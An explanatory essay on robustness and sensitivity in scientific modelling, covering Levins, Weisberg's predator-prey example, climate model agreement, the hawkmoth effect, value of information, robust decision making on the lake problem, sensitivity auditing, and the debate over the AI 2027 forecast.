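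Levins's main example is the theorem that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common. A specialist species triples in a wet year and falls to a fifth of its size in a dry one, while a generalist grows by 20% every year. After one wet and one dry year, the specialist is at 3 × 0.2, or 60%, of its original number and the generalist is at 144%. If instead every year is the same and each animal meets wet and dry patches equally often, the specialist multiplies by an average of 1.6 a year, compared with 1.2 for the generalist. Levins reached the theorem's conclusion with a model of two environments, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that added simple genetics.

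Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models proves very little. A result that follows from all the models is true if scientists know that at least one of them is true, but it could be false if all the models are false or nobody knows whether any is true. Levins called his models lies, so his own method seems unable to show that a shared result is true. According to Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, Orzack and Sober concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

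Levins replied that a model is usually partly true. Several models may share a part, C, and differ in other parts, V1, V2 and so on. If C leads to a result R with every V, and the Vs cover all the possibilities, then C alone leads to R. If the Vs cover only some possibilities, the case that C alone leads to R is weaker, but it improves as the Vs become more varied. Observation must determine whether C is true.

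This answers the logical objection well, but it also limits what agreement between models can show. Robustness analysis establishes that R doesn't depend on the Vs, so the argument for R rests on C. If C is wrong, adding more models that contain it doesn't strengthen that argument.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, made the procedure more exact with the example of predators and prey. In the simplest model, the numbers of prey (V) and predators (P) change according to

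dV/dt = r·V − a·V·P

dP/dt = b·a·V·P − m·P

Here r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, a is how efficiently predators catch prey, and b is how efficiently they turn food into offspring. On average there are r/a predators and m/(a·b) prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the average number of prey goes up. The table uses a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, and assumes the pesticide lowers r from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises m from 0.2 to 0.3.

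| Model | Prey, before and after pesticide | Predators, before and after pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest model | 200, then 300 | 50, then 40 |
| With an upper limit of 1,000 on the prey | 200, then 300 | 40, then 28 |

In the simplest model, both populations rise and fall in cycles forever. Adding an upper limit on prey removes these endless cycles, so they are not robust. The effect of the pesticide remains, both in this model and in a third that limits how much predators can eat.

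Weisberg next looks for the structure that produces the shared result. In this case, the prey's growth rate mostly determines the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly determines the number of prey. The robust theorem is then that, other things being equal, a general pesticide increases the number of prey and reduces the number of predators wherever that structure exists. The last step is to find out which disturbances stop the structure from producing this result. Anyone applying the theorem to a particular farm still has to show that the structure exists there and that nothing else interferes.

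Weisberg concedes that agreement among models does not itself confirm the theorem. The theorem's support comes from the earlier success of such equations in describing real populations. But he claims that if a sufficiently varied set of models all contain a structure, the real system very likely has it too. That seems too strong, since modellers may all include a structure only because they learned the same theory. Philosophers still disagree about whether agreement among models can confirm anything, as Harris recounts.

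In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examined several arguments for trusting a result because today's climate models agree on it. She called her findings disappointing because the arguments don't show that such a result is likely to be true, or that scientists should become significantly more confident in it.

How strongly agreement among models supports a hypothesis depends largely on whether the models make independent errors. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%, and each model is twice as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false. Support from five independent models raises the credence to 97%. If the five are copies of one model, it rises only to 67%. Climate models share equations, data and sometimes code, so the right figure for them is between these two, but its exact value is unknown.

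Dethier attributes the problem to how agreement is used, not to the models. Many questions in climate science involve hypotheses that can be true together, such as warming of more than 2 °C and warming of more than 3 °C. A model that projects 4 °C agrees with both, so counting the models that agree discards information about how much warming each one projects. When the hypotheses exclude each other, agreement can be better evidence.

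### Small errors in the equations

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee nearly correct forecasts, so relying on one model may not be enough. Weather forecasters handle uncertain starting conditions by running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting probabilities. In *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues accept that this works for errors in the starting point, but not for structural model error, a mismatch between the model's equations and how the real system changes. Frigg and colleagues claim that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model can spoil the predictions that decisions require, and that replacing single predictions with probabilities doesn't help. Philosophers call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy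 with the butterfly effect.

A small error in a model's rule can make an ensemble misleading. Suppose a model doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. The true rule also adds 0.001 at each step, which the modeller doesn't know. The modeller runs an ensemble from starting values in an interval 0.0001 wide that includes the true one. After eight steps the ensemble covers an interval 0.026 wide, but the true value is 0.255 away from where the model would put it from the same start. No run in the ensemble therefore ends at a value that could actually occur.

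After twenty steps, the ensemble and one run with the true rule have both spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and they now give the same probabilities. Small structural errors can therefore ruin a forecast of the next few steps without changing the long-run pattern. This matters for climate projections, which mostly concern long-run averages.

Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have rejected the hawkmoth argument. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) object to its use as a general argument against a broad range of models, including some climate models. In the talk *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Winsberg also discusses the attempt to use the argument to shift the burden of proof. Other criticisms are that theorems about stability don't have the consequences that Frigg's group draws from them, and that an illustrative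 example can't establish those consequences either.

Frigg and Leonard Smith restated their claim in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022). The claim applies to structurally unstable models, in which very small changes to the equations can change the kind of behaviour they produce. Exponential growth is an example, since even the smallest crowding term turns endless growth into a plateau. The doubling rule is not structurally unstable. An error of 0.001 in the rule has almost the same effect as an error of 0.001 in the starting value, so a wider ensemble would have included the true outcome.

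All weather models have structural errors, but their probabilities are still useful because forecasters compare them with the actual weather every day and correct them. The strong version of the claim therefore can't be true of nonlinear models in general. But nobody can check a projection for 2100 this way before acting on it. For long-range models, then, Frigg and colleagues seem to be right that the people who rely on a projection should have to explain why its errors would stay small.

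### Sensitive forecasts and sensitive decisions

A forecast can depend heavily on an assumption that makes no difference to what anyone should do. Suppose option A always pays $10, and option B pays $14 or $0 with equal chance. B is worth $7 on average, so someone who must choose now should take A. Someone who could learn B's payoff first would take B when it pays $14 and A otherwise, for an average of $12. The value of information is the difference, $12 − $10 = $2, which is the most that someone who cares only about the average should pay to learn B's payoff before choosing.

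If B's payoff were either 9 or 0 instead, it would still vary widely, and a sensitivity analysis would still rank the unknown factor first. But A would be the better choice in both cases, so learning B's payoff would not change the decision.

Research is seldom conclusive, so suppose a study of the original B gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a favourable result, B is worth 0.8 × 14, or 11.2, which is more than A. Since half of all results are favourable, the study is worth 0.6 in advance. If the study were right only 70% of the time, B would be worth 9.8 after a favourable result, which is less than A. Nobody should then switch to B, so the study would have no value for this decision, even though it would change people's beliefs.

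The value of conclusive information about B also depends on the chance of the high payoff. It is 0.4 if the chance is 10% and 1 if the chance is 90%. It is highest, about 2.9, at a chance of five in seven, where the two options are equally good on average.

An argument for a policy depends on an assumption only if changing the assumption would change the choice of policy. In Hänsel and colleagues' updated version of DICE, for example, replacing Nordhaus's discounting with the experts' median view matters a great deal for setting a carbon tax, but little for deciding whether to aim for about 2 °C.

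### Robust decision making

Kwakkel describes a situation as deeply uncertain if the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, which outcomes matter most, or how likely the various inputs are. In such a situation, he considers it highly misleading to predict the future and then choose the best plan for that prediction. Robust decision making starts from the plans instead:

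1. The participants propose several plans.
2. The analyst runs every plan through the same ensemble of futures, which includes competing theories.
3. The analyst uses scenario discovery to find the combinations of settings under which a plan fails.
4. The participants revise the plan, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it, and the analyst tests it again.

The participants can wait to consider probability until they know which failures remain. Then they only have to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about.

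Kwakkel demonstrates his software on the lake problem, a standard test case in which a town's phosphorus runs into a lake. Each year the lake removes a fraction b of its phosphorus, X, and recycles an amount X^q/(1 + X^q) from its sediment. Once X passes a critical level, recycling exceeds removal and the lake stays polluted even if the town stops emitting. The default value of b is 0.42, and the range is 0.1 to 0.45. With q at 2 and no natural inflow, the critical level is about 0.54 at the default b. A plan that lets X rise to 0.4 therefore looks safe at the default, but it fails if b is below about 0.34, which is most of the range. A more robust plan would keep X low at first while the town measures b.

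The same list of deeply uncertain settings mixes facts about a lake with an ethical choice, the discount factor, which ranges from 0.93 to 0.99 (a discount rate of roughly 1 to 7.5% a year).

Analysts must also choose a measure of robustness. Kwakkel sorts these measures into three families, based on whether a plan meets a minimum standard, on regret, or on summary statistics of the outcomes. Different measures can favour different plans. Suppose one plan scores 10 if AI develops quickly and 2 if it develops slowly, another scores 2 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 in either case. The compromise has a maximum regret of 6, compared with 8 for each of the others, so minimising the maximum regret selects it. Yet one of the other two plans has an expected score of at least 6, whatever probability someone gives to fast development.

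In his critique of AI 2027, titotal urged people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI. One reply was that such plans may not exist, or may not be good in any future. For example, someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might go into state politics immediately, while someone who expects it in thirty years would do better to build expertise first. A compromise between the two could easily be worse than either plan.

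### Settings chosen for their results

An analyst who knows what answer a client wants can often produce it without making a false statement. If ten disputed settings each allow a choice that raises a cost estimate by 10%, making all ten choices multiplies the estimate by 2.6. A reviewer who examines the choices one at a time may find each defensible. The analyst can then vary each setting by 5%, find that the conclusion never changes, and report the conclusion as robust.

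Decimal places can make a forecast seem more reliable than it is. A wait of 69.1 years sounds like a measurement, but with a 10% error in g, the true figure could be anywhere from 63 to 77 years. A model's size can mislead readers in the same way. Levins observed in 1993 that very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not made conspicuously more precise predictions than simple ones. Each added parameter brings its own error, and complex models are often more sensitive to errors.

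Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis to the way people build and use a model. Saltelli and his co-authors set out its rules in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, whose title comes from a novel by Alessandro Manzoni in which a priest uses Latin to put off a young man who wants to marry. There are seven checks:

- whether somebody is using the mathematics to impress or to silence opponents
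- which assumptions the modellers made without stating them
- whether anyone has shrunk or exaggerated the uncertainty in the inputs to suit a purpose
- whether the modellers looked for the sensitive assumptions before publishing, rather than leaving critics to find them
- whether outsiders can follow and repeat the work
- whether the model addresses the right question, as well as calculating correctly
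- whether the sensitivity analysis varied all the uncertain inputs together

All the checks except the last, which is a calculation, require judgement, and the auditor may have interests too. A company that dislikes a regulation could use these checks to attack any model whose results support it, since hardly any model would pass them all. An audit is fairer if it covers the models on both sides and shows whether correcting a fault changes the conclusion.

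### A flawed model or an unstated one

titotal argued that people shouldn't popularise forecasts like AI 2027, because others make serious life decisions on the basis of what he considers a shoddy toy model. In physics, he pointed out, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a good record against data before anyone takes it seriously.

Defenders of such forecasts answer that someone who ignores them is still relying on a model. A person who stays in the same job and saves for retirement as usual is assuming that the next few decades will resemble the last few. That assumption may be no better supported than AI 2027's, and it is harder to criticise because nobody has written it down. Outsiders found the errors in AI 2027's timelines partly because the code was public, and the authors later corrected several of them.

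This is a strong argument for publishing a flawed model, but a weaker one for acting on it. People know when they have only a vague hunch, but they may take a precise date in a forecast too literally. The harm depends on the decision. Most people can recover from saving less for a few years if the forecast is wrong. A forecast should meet a much higher standard before anyone relies on it for a choice that cannot be undone.
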